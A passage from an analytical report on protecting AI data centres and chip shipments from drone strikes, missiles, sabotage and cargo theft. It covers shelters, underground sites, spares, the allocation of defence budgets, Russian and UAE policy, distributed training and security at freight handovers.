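Work on Level III stopped for lack of money before the design could be tested, with the structures between 10% and 56% complete. The Restoration Agency had spent at least $380 million on it, and foreign donors had declined to fund an expensive, untested design. Overpricing may have worsened the shortage, as the commission found that the agency's building sites cost three to four times the market price.

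A data-centre company could easily afford Level II. If a gigawatt campus had 12 large transformers, shelters at $3 million each would cost $36 million, or about 0.1% of a $38 billion campus. Even at four times that price, they would cost less than 0.4%. It would be best to build them before the site opens, because Ukrainian News reports that workers have to switch off the equipment while they put up a shelter.

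### What burial protects

Ukrenergo has also put one substation in an underground concrete bunker and started on a second, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Each costs tens of millions of dollars, and the operator has nearly 100 key substations. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* puts the cost of sheltering roughly 100 substations at about $100 million, which is inconsistent with its own figure for one substation. At $20 million each, burying 100 would cost $2 billion.

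Some data centres are already underground. Lefdal in Norway occupies a former olivine mine, and the Pionen data centre in Stockholm is in an old bunker under granite. The UAE is considering burying parts of its largest planned AI campus. Tens of metres of solid rock can stop drones and most missiles, though a few air forces have bombs that penetrate deep underground.

A buried hall still has to release its heat at the surface. A 100-megawatt hall whose cooling water warms by 10°C on its way through needs about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, enough to empty an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. An underground tank could cover a short interruption, but for anything longer the operator needs cooling towers outdoors or a pipe to a river or fjord.

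Electricity has to come in from outside too. Diesel generators could sit in the mine, but they would burn roughly 600,000 litres a day at full load and need air shafts and exhausts. The fibre usually leaves through the same few tunnels as the power cables. An attack on the surface equipment or the nearby grid can therefore stop a hall without damaging its computers. When drones attacked the Yandex site in Vladimir, they also knocked out two local substations, according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026).

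Burying the halls is still valuable because servers and networking make up about two-thirds of a site's cost. If they survive an attack, the owner faces an outage but keeps the chips. The outage may be long, so the owner also has good reason to shelter the transformers and keep spares.

### Russia's decree on poorly protected sites

On 24 August 2026 President Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if the owner fails to protect it. Grounds include late or missing security measures, ineffective measures against drones and slow repairs after an attack, according to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026). The state property agency manages the property by default and can exercise the owner's rights, but can't sell it. The decree sets no time limit on this control.

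Meduza's *Putin’s decree allowing the state to take over companies* (2026) reports that First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said this was not nationalisation. He may be right legally, because the owner keeps title to the company, but the distinction might mean little to an owner who loses control of it indefinitely.

The decree covers communications facilities, and operators told Kommersant (*Стойки за ценой не постоят*) that this includes large data centres. They said they now had to show they could prevent many kinds of incident, from drone strikes to cyberattacks. They expected to raise prices to cover the extra security.

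There is a case for putting pressure on owners, because a bank's customers suffer when its data centre fails, and the owner may not consider their losses when deciding how much concrete to buy. But the owner doesn't control the country's air defences. Under this decree, it could lose control of its business after the armed forces fail to stop a drone, and it can't know in advance which measures officials will later call ineffective.

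The first drones hit Yandex just over six weeks after the decree, which was too soon for much building work. By 18 October Sberbank and the internet company VK had also had data centres attacked, five in all. A task force at the digital ministry then issued recommendations for every data centre in the country, old or new. CNews' *Власти выдали ЦОДам требования по защите от атак БПЛА* (2026) describes three categories:

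| Category | Damage could disrupt | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Key state functions for an hour or more | Underground, in rock or in a bunker |
| K2 | Important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | Solid structure above ground |
| K3 | Individual organisations, without wide effects on the state | Ordinary building above ground |

The building types come from Klerk.ru's *Для российских ЦОДов определили правила защиты от беспилотников*. The task force also wants operators to shield halls, cooling and power from blast and fragments, make sites less visible from the air and duplicate critical services. Experts told the press that the work could take six months to a year and raise prices by 5% to 10%. That estimate seems too low for a K1 site that would have to move underground, so it probably covers only nets, walls and sensors.

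An investor quoted in Sia.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* considers spending 5% to 10% of a site's cost on protection trivial next to losing 87% of its value. He leaves out the chance of being hit. If the protection always worked, it would pay for itself where the chance of such a loss over the site's life was above roughly 6% to 12%. If it worked half the time, the threshold would double. Drones attacked five of Russia's 181 data centres, or nearly 3%, in under two weeks, so a large site near Moscow could well be above either threshold, though a small office data centre in Siberia may not be.

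The government does not appear to have taken over a data centre under the decree yet. UA.News' *In Russia, businesses are now being fined for inadequate protection against drones* relays a claim from a Ukrainian commentator's Telegram channel that the Siberian region of Tomsk has introduced fines for companies, of up to about $2,400 for a repeat offence. Fines that small would hardly influence the owner of a large data centre, though the threat of a takeover might.

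### Spares, contracts and copies

When something is too large to shelter, fast repair may be the best defence. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, believes that only air defence can protect its thermal power plants from missiles, so it has concentrated on restoring them quickly. It spent nearly $240 million on repairs from 2022 to 2024. Ukrenergo holds two to three times as much spare high-voltage equipment as the rules require, while most regional companies have very little.

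A spare transformer has to match the voltage and size of the one it replaces, and the owner should store it away from the site. Companies can save money by using the same model at several sites and sharing the spares. If ten sites each have an independent 5% chance of losing a transformer in a given year, two shared spares are enough in almost 99% of years. If a war raises the chance to 50% at every site, two spares are enough in only about 5% of years.

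Chips are harder to stockpile because they are expensive and soon become outdated. A 5% reserve at a gigawatt campus would leave about $1.3 billion of servers and networking equipment idle. A contract giving the owner priority in the supplier's next deliveries might cost much less, but it would only help if the supplier honoured it when other customers were also waiting.

Yandex had to look for equipment after the strikes. An industry source told Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and other companies thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports Yandex's announcement on 26 October that its three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites. If that is true, the company avoided the hardest purchase by moving the chips it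 already had.

After the first two attacks, Yandex also agreed with three rival cloud companies to speed up the transfer of customers. One of the three was VK Cloud, and drones attacked a VK data centre about a week later. An operator could save some days by signing such agreements in advance, but it should choose partners that the same enemy is unlikely to reach.

Off-site copies help crews repair the building as well as recover the data. Crews need wiring plans, equipment settings and the building management system's software, all of which could be destroyed in a control room fire.

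### Halving the repair time

A hypothetical 200-megawatt site has a 20% chance of being attacked each year. An attack has a 60% chance of success, and a successful attack removes 100 megawatts for eight months. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 × 8 = 96 megawatt-months a year.

Concrete shelters that halve the chance of a successful hit, from 60% to 30%, reduce the loss to 48. Halving the repair time from eight months to four also reduces it to 48. To achieve that, the owner has to shorten whichever job takes longest. If all the jobs can run at the same time, they might look like this:

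| Job | No preparation | Spare transformers | Spares and a priority contract for servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Cooling | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Servers | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Transformers | 8 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| **Site back in service** | **8 months** | **6 months** | **4 months** |

Spare transformers shorten transformer replacement by seven months but the whole repair by only two, because the site then has to wait for servers. The priority contract alone would save no time, since the transformers would still take eight months.

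Shelters and faster repair save the same amount of computing on average, but the outages differ. Shelters leave the owner with a 6% chance each year of losing 100 megawatts for eight months, while faster repair leaves the chance at 12% but shortens the outage to four months. A cloud company whose customers would leave for good after six months might prefer faster repair, while a developer that can't tolerate any interruption would prefer shelters.

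In a long war the enemy can hit the site again after each repair. Suppose the site runs for an average of six months before a successful hit and then takes six months to repair, so it works 50% of the time. Halving the repair time raises that to 67% (six months out of every nine), and so does halving the rate of successful hits (12 months out of every 18). But the site that relies on fast repair needs a new set of parts every nine months instead of every 18, and once its spares run out, it has to wait as long as everyone else for more.

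## The number of targets and the sharing of limited defences

A country with a hundred large data centres can't station air defences beside all of them, so it has to choose which to protect. The best choice depends on how much computing power each site has and on whether the attacker can see the defences.

### How concentrated AI computing is

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centres, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers. Five American sites had 28% of it:

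| Site | Owner | Power for computers | Share of tracked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 7.9% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 6.6% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 5.2% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 4.3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 4.1% |

These capacity figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking also changes quickly. In early November, the same page still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts.

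In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing. If that share still roughly applies, the five largest sites hold about an eighth of the total, and the largest holds 3% to 4%.

Losing the largest site, Colossus 2, would leave the world with nearly all its AI computing power, but it could cripple the site's owner, SpaceXAI. Colossus 2 has about five times as much computing power as Colossus 1, the only other SpaceXAI site in Epoch AI's data. Larger owners such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are less exposed because each has computing power at many sites. Together, those five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

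The concentration is much stronger by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave 75% and 15% for a set of 500 supercomputers, but the methods differ too much for the figures to show that China's share has fallen.

Within the United States, the sites are far apart. Of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. No single air defence battery could cover even the 15 in Texas. A programme to protect every American data centre would be far larger, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 of them, most of which are not large AI sites.

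Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year, which is about the same rate. The damage from losing the largest site is therefore rising in absolute terms, but that site's share of the world's computing power is probably fairly stable.

### One large campus or many small sites

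A single campus is cheaper to guard than several smaller ones with the same total area, partly because it needs less fence. A square campus of 25 square kilometres has a 20-kilometre perimeter, while 25 separate squares of one square kilometre each would need 100 kilometres of fence in total. Splitting a site into *n* equal parts of the same shape as the original multiplies the total perimeter by the square root of *n*.

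The number of guards can rise faster, because every site needs its own gate, patrol and control room. At the earlier assumed price of $500,000 a year per post, a large campus with 30 posts would cost $15 million a year to guard, while 25 small sites with ten posts each would cost $125 million. Even the larger sum is less than 0.1% of the $190 billion that five gigawatts of AI data centres would cost, so the cost of guards alone is a weak reason to build one huge campus.

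Air defence is a stronger reason, because each site needs its own short-range guns and crews. A large missile battery and its missiles cost roughly a billion dollars, but one battery can protect several sites if they are close enough together.

Splitting a large campus into several sites can limit the damage from one attack. A campus of many halls already has some protection, because a single drone usually damages only one hall. The greater dangers are that all the halls may depend on the same substation, gas pipeline or fibre route, and that an enemy can concentrate its whole attack on one place. Splitting the campus removes the shared dependence only if the new sites have separate power, gas and fibre connections.

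A compromise is to build several sites a few kilometres apart, each with its own substation, all covered by the same missile battery. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about ten kilometres apart as one data centre, so some campuses on its list may already have part of this protection.

### Dividing a defence budget

Attackers respond to defences by looking for less protected targets, which Zhuang and Bier (2007) consider the fundamental difference between protection against people and protection against disasters such as floods. A planner who ranks sites by past attacks can therefore spend a lot of money and only shift the next attack to another site.

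*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) first considers independent sites, where money spent on one does not protect the others. The defender spends first, and the attacker then sees the defences and attacks the site where it expects to gain most. The defender should therefore spend on the site most attractive to the attacker until it is only as attractive as the second, then on both until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out.

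Take three invented sites, A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 2. Spending *x* on a site cuts the chance of a successful attack there to e^(−x), so one unit cuts it to 37% and two units to 14%. The defender has two units in all. The best plan makes A and B equally attractive:

**10e^(−a) = 6e^(−b), where a + b = 2**

The equation gives a − b = ln(10/6), or about 0.51, so the defender spends about 1.25 on A and 0.75 on B. The expected loss from an attack on either site is then about 2.85. The loss at C would be only 2 even without protection, so the attacker has no reason to attack it.

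Other ways to spend the same two units do worse:

| Plan | Spending on A, B, C | Expected loss at A, B, C | Loss where the attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 2 | 10 |
| Everything on A | 2, 0, 0 | 1.35, 6, 2 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 5.13, 3.08, 1.03 | 5.13 |
| In proportion to value | 1.11, 0.67, 0.22 | 3.29, 3.08, 1.60 | 3.29 |
| Best plan | 1.25, 0.75, 0 | 2.85, 2.85, 2 | 2.85 |

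In this example, sharing defences equally leaves the defender with nearly twice the loss of the best plan. Sharing them in proportion to each target's value comes much closer to the best plan, and a government that can't estimate the effect of each measure could reasonably start with that.

C is worth protecting only once the expected loss at A and B has fallen to 2. This takes ln(10/2) ≈ 1.61 units of defence at A and ln(6/2) ≈ 1.10 at B, about 2.7 in total. With 4 units to share, the best plan puts about 2.04 at A, 1.53 at B and 0.43 at C, and the expected loss is then 1.3 at each.

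The attacker may value the sites differently from the defender. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences, and finds that leaving a site vulnerable can be best even if protecting it would be free. Suppose C is famous, so that hitting it is worth 3 to the attacker, though the defender still loses only 2. Under the best plan above, the attacker strikes C and the defender loses 2. If someone offers free guards who cut the chance of a successful attack on C by 10%, the attacker's expected gain there falls to 2.7, so it strikes A or B instead and the defender loses 2.85. On these numbers the defender should turn down the guards, although few governments would want to justify that decision to the people who work at C.

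Some spending protects every site at once. Powell's examples are border defence, intelligence and counterterrorism, and a national radar network works similarly. Suppose a radar network costs one unit and gives each of ten equally valuable sites as much protection as 0.3 units of local spending. Matching it with local defences would take three units. With only two sites, it would take just 0.6 units, so local defences would be the better purchase. Countries with many sites should therefore generally put a larger share of their money into shared defences.

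Valuing each target separately can also be misleading. Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, add a stage in which the defender makes the best use of whatever survives the attack. If either of two substations can run a campus, losing one has almost no effect but losing both shuts the campus down, so a planner who considered them one at a time might protect neither.

All these numbers depend on how hard the attacker tries. Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, notes that Bier and colleagues leave out the attacker's effort, and makes the chance of success depend on both sides' resources. A defence that stops most raids by 20 drones may do badly against 200, so a government that plans for the smaller raid could greatly overestimate how safe its best-protected site is.

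### When splitting a site reduces the loss

The same formula can show whether splitting a campus helps. In this example, the total value is 10, the total budget is 2, and the defender divides both equally between the sites. An attack destroys either a whole site or nothing. In the last column, the enemy makes ten independent attacks, spread evenly over the sites, before any site can be repaired.

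| Number of sites | Chance that an attack succeeds | Most that one attack can destroy | Expected loss from one attack | Expected loss from ten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 37% | 5 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 2 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 82% | 1 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

Splitting the campus into two sites raises the expected loss from one attack, because each site gets half the protection, which makes an attack 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Splitting it into ten lowers the expected loss, because each site is too small for its loss to matter much. A defender with less money has more reason to split, and with a total budget below about 1.4, even two sites would have a lower expected loss than one.

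Against ten attacks, the single well-defended campus does slightly better than the alternatives. Dispersal works best against an enemy who can make only a few strikes, such as a sabotage group or a country with few long-range missiles. An owner who could not survive losing everything may still prefer ten sites, because ten attacks would destroy them all only if each attack succeeded at a different site.

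### When the attacker cannot see the defences

In the Colonel Blotto game, a classic problem in game theory, two sides divide their forces among several sites without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more to a site wins it. A defender with 30 units might put 10 at each of three sites. An attacker with 30 could then send 15, 15 and 0, and win two of them. The defender could beat that attack with 20, 0 and 10, but would lose two sites to an attacker who sent 0, 15 and 15. Any fixed plan has such a weakness, so both sides need to vary their plans at random.

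Secrecy is particularly useful for a defence that can only be in one place. Suppose two sites are worth 10 each and share one mobile gun unit, which stops 90% of attacks on the site it is guarding. An attacker who knows where the unit is will strike the other site and cause a loss of 10. If the unit moves unpredictably between the two, half the attacks will hit the guarded site, and the expected loss falls to 5.5.

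In the example with sites A, B and C, secrecy would not help, because the defender can divide the money as finely as it likes. The best plan already limits the loss to 2.85 wherever the attacker strikes, and varying it at random would only leave one site or another weaker on a given night.

Satellite images show concrete walls, but guns on trucks can move overnight. A government could therefore plan shelters with the three-site method and keep the positions of its mobile units secret.

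Bier and colleagues find that the defender in their model prefers to make its plan public. This makes sense where the two sides value sites differently, because protection can steer the attacker towards a target that matters less to the defender, but only if the attacker knows about it.

Visible protection can also reveal which sites are weak or important. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines a defender who knows which sites are weak, facing an attacker who does not. Extra spending makes a weak site safer but may draw attention to it. If a company builds a shelter around one of its three substations, an observer may guess that the campus depends on that one. Building identical shelters around all three would avoid this problem but cost three times as much.

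### The UAE's plan for a 5-gigawatt campus

The UAE is facing this choice at one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. The original plan, announced in 2025, was for a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September 2026 that officials were revising the plan. Four of the report's six unnamed sources said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country.

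Some of the sources also described interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Officials were considering underground sites, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data.

G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This is compatible with the sources' accounts, since two of them expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. That phase has 1 gigawatt of capacity and costs $30 billion.

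*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) says that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved a new masterplan, or how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. The headline makes the change sound more settled than the article does.

If the sources are right, a fifth of the planned capacity will still stand in one place. Iran's armed forces have already published a video with a map of the site. The air defences of a nearby air base that hosts American troops may help to protect the data centre, but Iran has also attacked the base. Epoch AI expects the computing power at the site to grow eightfold between December 2026 and the start of 2028, so the first phase needs protection soon, whatever happens to the other four gigawatts.

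Iran can reach every part of the UAE, which further limits the value of dispersing data centres within the country. Eight sites of 500 megawatts would reduce the damage from each successful strike, but would also give the armed forces eight more places to defend. Dispersal would help most if Iran had few weapons to spare for data centres, and least in a long campaign like the one in March. Sites abroad would be further from the danger, but would do less for the UAE's ambition to become an AI power.

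### Spreading a training run over several sites

A company can serve users from many sites and run separate experiments in different places. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that serving users took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and research and training the other half. A single large training run is harder to split between sites, because its chips have to keep exchanging results.

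Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* argues that a dispersed AI cluster gives less useful performance for the same money and takes longer to train a model. This is certainly true if distant chips must work on the same part of the model. Such chips may exchange results thousands of times in one training step. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so 4,000 exchanges in sequence would add 20 seconds to a step that might otherwise take ten seconds.

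Developers can avoid most of these exchanges by giving each site a complete copy of the model. Each copy trains on different data, and after every step the sites average their adjustments to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every site has to send about two terabytes per step. With a step every ten seconds, this requires 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Companies can lease or build fibre with that capacity. Over an ordinary 100-gigabit line, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

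In a newer approach, sites train separate copies of the model for many steps before merging them. In the same example, merging every 100 steps reduces average traffic to 16 gigabits per second, and sending each number at a quarter of the usual precision reduces it to 4. Douillard and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, combined these ideas and sent the model in pieces while training continued. They reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth on models with billions of parameters. The largest current models are much bigger, so the method may work less well for them.

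In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread across sites thousands of kilometres apart. It judged the run feasible but expected companies to prefer single campuses at first. Power shortages may lead developers to distribute training sooner than fear of attack does.

Efficiency falls mainly because the copies drift apart between merges, so the developer may need more training to reach the same quality. If efficiency fell by 5%, a gigawatt of equipment would do the work of about 950 megawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the lost capacity would be worth about $1.9 billion.

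Whether splitting a training run across sites is worth the added time depends on the danger of attack. In the earlier example, a missile strike destroyed a 300-megawatt campus on day 60 of a 90-day run, and the model was 40 days late. Suppose the developer had instead used three 100-megawatt sites, which made the run 5% longer. Without an attack, the run would take 94.5 days. If one site were lost on day 60, the other two would finish around day 112, making the model 22 days late instead of 40.

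With three sites, the developer accepts a guaranteed delay of 4.5 days to avoid a possible delay of 18 more. If only the average delay matters, the three sites are better once the chance of such a strike during the run exceeds about 20%. Few places outside a war zone are that dangerous. The threshold would be lower if the developer also counted the cost of the lost chips.

This benefit depends on software that lets the remaining sites continue without the lost one. If all three have to exchange results after every step, losing one site or a link between them stops the whole run until engineers reorganise it.

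### Who should pay

Companies usually compare the cost of protection with their own expected losses. Stein argues that infrastructure companies leave out even their own losses from a possible attack, because they focus on the cost of building and running a site. He recommends adjusting for the risk of attack when comparing the costs of sites. This would be an improvement, but it would still leave out other people's losses.

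Suppose a $10 million shelter lowers the chance of a long outage by ten percentage points. An outage would cost the operator $50 million and its customers $200 million. The shelter would save the operator only $5 million on average, so the operator doesn't build it, even though it would save the operator and its customers $25 million in total. Customers could pay for the shelter through higher prices, but many can't judge how well a data centre would withstand a drone.

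Renting makes this problem more common in AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. The cloud company decides how thick the walls are, but its customer may lose months of training in an attack. A large customer can negotiate a contract that requires spare transformers and checkpoints stored far away. A small customer probably has to accept the standard terms.

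*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) shows that spending more to protect one location raises the likelihood of an attack on the others. If two companies each have a site worth 10, and an attacker is certain to destroy the weaker one, each company expects to lose 5 when their defences are equal. If one adds slightly more protection, its expected loss falls to zero and the other's rises to 10. The other company then has an incentive to add even more. Both can keep spending this way, and one site will still be destroyed unless the defences become good enough to stop the attack.

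Companies left to themselves could spend too much on measures that divert an attack to a neighbour and too little on measures that protect the whole area. If an air defence unit costs $30 million a year and is worth $15 million a year to each of three nearby companies, no company will buy it alone, although it is worth $45 million a year to the three together. Each may also hope that the other two will pay.

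Bier and colleagues find that the defender does better with centralised than with decentralised allocation, which supports giving a government the final say over how to share scarce defences. A company with sites across a country shares some of the government's incentive, because it gains nothing by pushing an attacker from one of its own buildings to another. But it doesn't bear the loss if the attacker moves to a competitor, and it can't order an air force battery to move.

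Operators could reasonably pay for guards, walls, spares and backups at their own sites, while the state runs air defence and intelligence. The state could recover part of the cost through a charge on large data centres. If protection were free, a company could build a campus in a dangerous place because land and power were cheap there, and leave taxpayers to pay for the interceptors. A higher charge in more exposed places would discourage this.

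One objection to charging companies for air defence is that they already pay taxes for national defence, and other industries aren't charged separately. This objection is strong for an ordinary data centre in a city that the armed forces would defend anyway, but weaker for a remote campus that needs its own air-defence battery.

In the UAE, the line between company and state is less clear. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is the country's national security adviser. This may make it easier to plan the data centres and their air defences together, but it could make it harder for the owners of other threatened sites to get their share of the country's air defences.

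## Protecting chips in transit

A data centre's walls, guards and air defences protect its chips only after the chips arrive. Before that, they pass through other companies' factories, aircraft, warehouses and trucks, few of which the buyer controls.

### The route to the data centre

Memory chips for an AI server bound for Texas might first fly from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging. The packaged chips then go to an assembly plant. Inside Retail Asia's *Asia's air cargo market is no longer defined by e-commerce* (2026) lists Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as increasingly important assembly hubs for AI servers. Mexico also assembles many for the American market. The finished server travels to the United States, usually waits in a warehouse, and completes the trip by truck.

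IATA's *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a report from the airlines' trade association, estimates how much of this trade goes by air:

| Goods | Share of trade value that goes by air |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | Over 99% |
| Data storage units | 68% |
| Servers | 56% |
| All AI-related goods | About 72% |

The overall share is based on 42 countries that account for 37% of world trade. IATA doesn't divide the rest between ships, trucks and trains. Many of the 44% of servers that don't fly probably cross from Mexico to the United States by truck. IATA's category of AI-related goods covers almost $4 trillion of trade a year, so it must include a lot of ordinary electronics.

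AI-related goods made up 53.5% of the value of air trade in those countries but only 7% of the weight, so they were worth about 15 times as much per kilogram as other air freight. A flagship server rack costs roughly $3 million, according to figures from the freight-monitoring company Overhaul in Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*. If a packed rack weighs 1.6 tonnes, a cargo plane with a 100-tonne load could carry 62 racks, worth $186 million. A truck carries far fewer, but a truckload is often worth more than $10 million.

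### Thefts of AI hardware

Most of the documented losses happened on the ground in the United States:

| Date | Place | Loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | California | Over $7 million of Nvidia chips | Thieves robbed a warehouse within a day of the planned delivery |
| July 2025 | Reno, Nevada | About $15 million of semiconductors and Apple products | A truckload vanished; police found the empty trailer two weeks later |
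| June 2026 | California | $13 million of server equipment | A car hit the escort, and the truck drove on |
| June 2026 | California | $10 million of rack components | A car hit the escort; the tracker apparently sent false locations |
| August 2026 | Oakland, California | $11.4 million of Nvidia hardware | A truck posing as a food haulier's collected the load |
| September 2026 | São Paulo airport | $470,000 of graphics cards | Police suspect three airport workers |

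Rogelberg's *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (2026) describes the two earliest cases. *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, from Tom's Hardware, covers the two latest.

The June thefts are less certain. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* relays details from NBC News, and Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* relays a WIRED investigation of what are probably the same two thefts. Two people in freight security confirmed the thefts to WIRED, but five police agencies did not.

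Estimates of the total loss vary. Blueconomy's *L'IA viaggia sui camion* reports Overhaul's figure of more than $150 million from June 2025 to June 2026. NBC puts it at over $100 million since June 2026 alone, and Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* adds that one theft in Reno this year accounted for $38 million.

Overhaul also claims that thefts of more than $30 million now occur weekly, which is hard to believe. At that rate, losses would total more than $390 million a quarter. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports second-quarter losses of $304.6 million from all cargo theft in the United States and Canada, including food and metals. Overhaul sells protection against cargo theft, so it benefits if shippers are worried.

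Even $150 million is small compared with what the industry buys. At Epoch AI's prices, it would buy the servers and networking for about six megawatts of data centre capacity. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* warns against overstating the trend, because AI equipment is still a small part of all cargo theft. A theft can still be very expensive for the company waiting for the load. Overhaul estimates that each dollar of stolen hardware causes about three dollars of other losses, such as contract penalties for late delivery.

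American export controls make the thefts more profitable. Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on China's black market, whereas stolen goods normally sell at a steep discount. Overhaul believes 60% to 70% of the stolen equipment leaves the country, although investigators have not publicly established where individual shipments went.

### Security at each handover

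Overhaul attributes 92% of thefts of high-value technology to deception, such as forged paperwork or a false carrier. Carefully checking who is collecting the load is therefore probably the most useful protection. In both escort cases that WIRED investigated, the trucking company's federal registration number had recently changed hands. Criminals acquire such numbers to book freight under the name of a company with a good record.

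A shipper can refuse carriers that have just changed owners and bar the ones it hires from subcontracting the job. Before releasing the load, warehouse staff can check the driver's identity and the truck's number plate against the booking. They can also call the carrier on a number they already had, since one in the booking email could belong to the thieves.

Staff close the trailer with a numbered seal and record the number. At the next handover, a broken seal or a different number shows that somebody has opened the doors. The seal doesn't stop a thief who poses as the carrier and drives away with it intact.

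Trackers are useful only if someone monitors them. The Nvidia hardware left Oakland on 29 August for Fort Worth, a drive of about three days, and the police received a report of the theft on 13 September. A late-arrival alarm could have alerted the police more than a week earlier. In one of the June thefts, the tracking app appears to have shown false locations. Trackers inside several pallets are harder to spoof than one on the trailer, and they keep tracking the goods if thieves move them to another truck.

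Parked trucks are easy targets. In April 2026, two vans followed a truck carrying valuable technology from California into an Arizona truck stop, according to CDLLife's *Arizona sheriff issues warning about I-40 truck stops*. A fenced and guarded car park reduces this risk, and two drivers who take turns can avoid most stops. Dispatchers can also vary routes and departure times, so a thief who has watched one delivery can't predict the next.

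Plain packaging helps too. *US$11.4 Million Worth Of NVIDIA Hardware Reportedly Vanished In California*, an article from the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, describes an earlier theft in which thieves took two trailers with Nvidia logos and found 20 tonnes of sand inside. The logos apparently attracted them. Plainly packaged loads still need more than ordinary security, but Verisk reports that computer shipments worth several million dollars often travel as conventional freight.

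An armed escort can deter robbers, where the law allows one. In Britain, for example, private guards generally can't carry guns. The escorts in one of the June thefts included off-duty police officers, but they had to stop after the collision while the truck continued. A second escort car could have stayed with the truck. Investigators think the drivers were involved in both thefts, and a guard in the cab might have noticed that the driver had left the route. BSI, the British standards company, similarly concludes from the hijacking of a guarded truck in Mexico in September 2025 that an escort alone doesn't guarantee security.

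Smuggling differs from theft because the person who sends chips to a banned country may be their legal owner, so intact seals and an honest driver don't rule it out. To prevent smuggling, sellers and governments have to check who the buyer is and whether the servers are still where the buyer said they would be.

### Sabotage and military attack

The cases above are all thefts, and none of the reports describes a confirmed military attack on a shipment of AI chips or sabotage of one. This may be partly because thieves want the chips intact, and a state that wants to stop an AI project can do more damage by attacking the data centre or the factory.

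Saboteurs have attacked air freight in general. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham. European officials blamed Russia, which denied involvement. A company shipping servers can guard its own pallets but must rely on the freight company to screen the other parcels on the aircraft.

Measures against theft differ in how much they would help against an attacker who wants to destroy the load:

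| Measure | Against theft or smuggling | Against sabotage or military attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted carriers and drivers | Stop most false carriers | Keep some saboteurs away from the load |
| Numbered seals | Show that somebody opened the load | Show possible tampering |
| Tracking | Helps police recover the goods | Little help |
| Secure parking | Deters thefts during stops | Makes arson harder |
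| Armed escort | Deters robbers | Deters a small group, but can't stop a missile |
| Varied routes and times | Make an ambush harder | Make an attack on a truck harder, but airports stay where they are |
| Split consignments | Limit the loss from one theft | Limit the loss from one strike |
| Checks on buyers | Hinder smuggling | No help |

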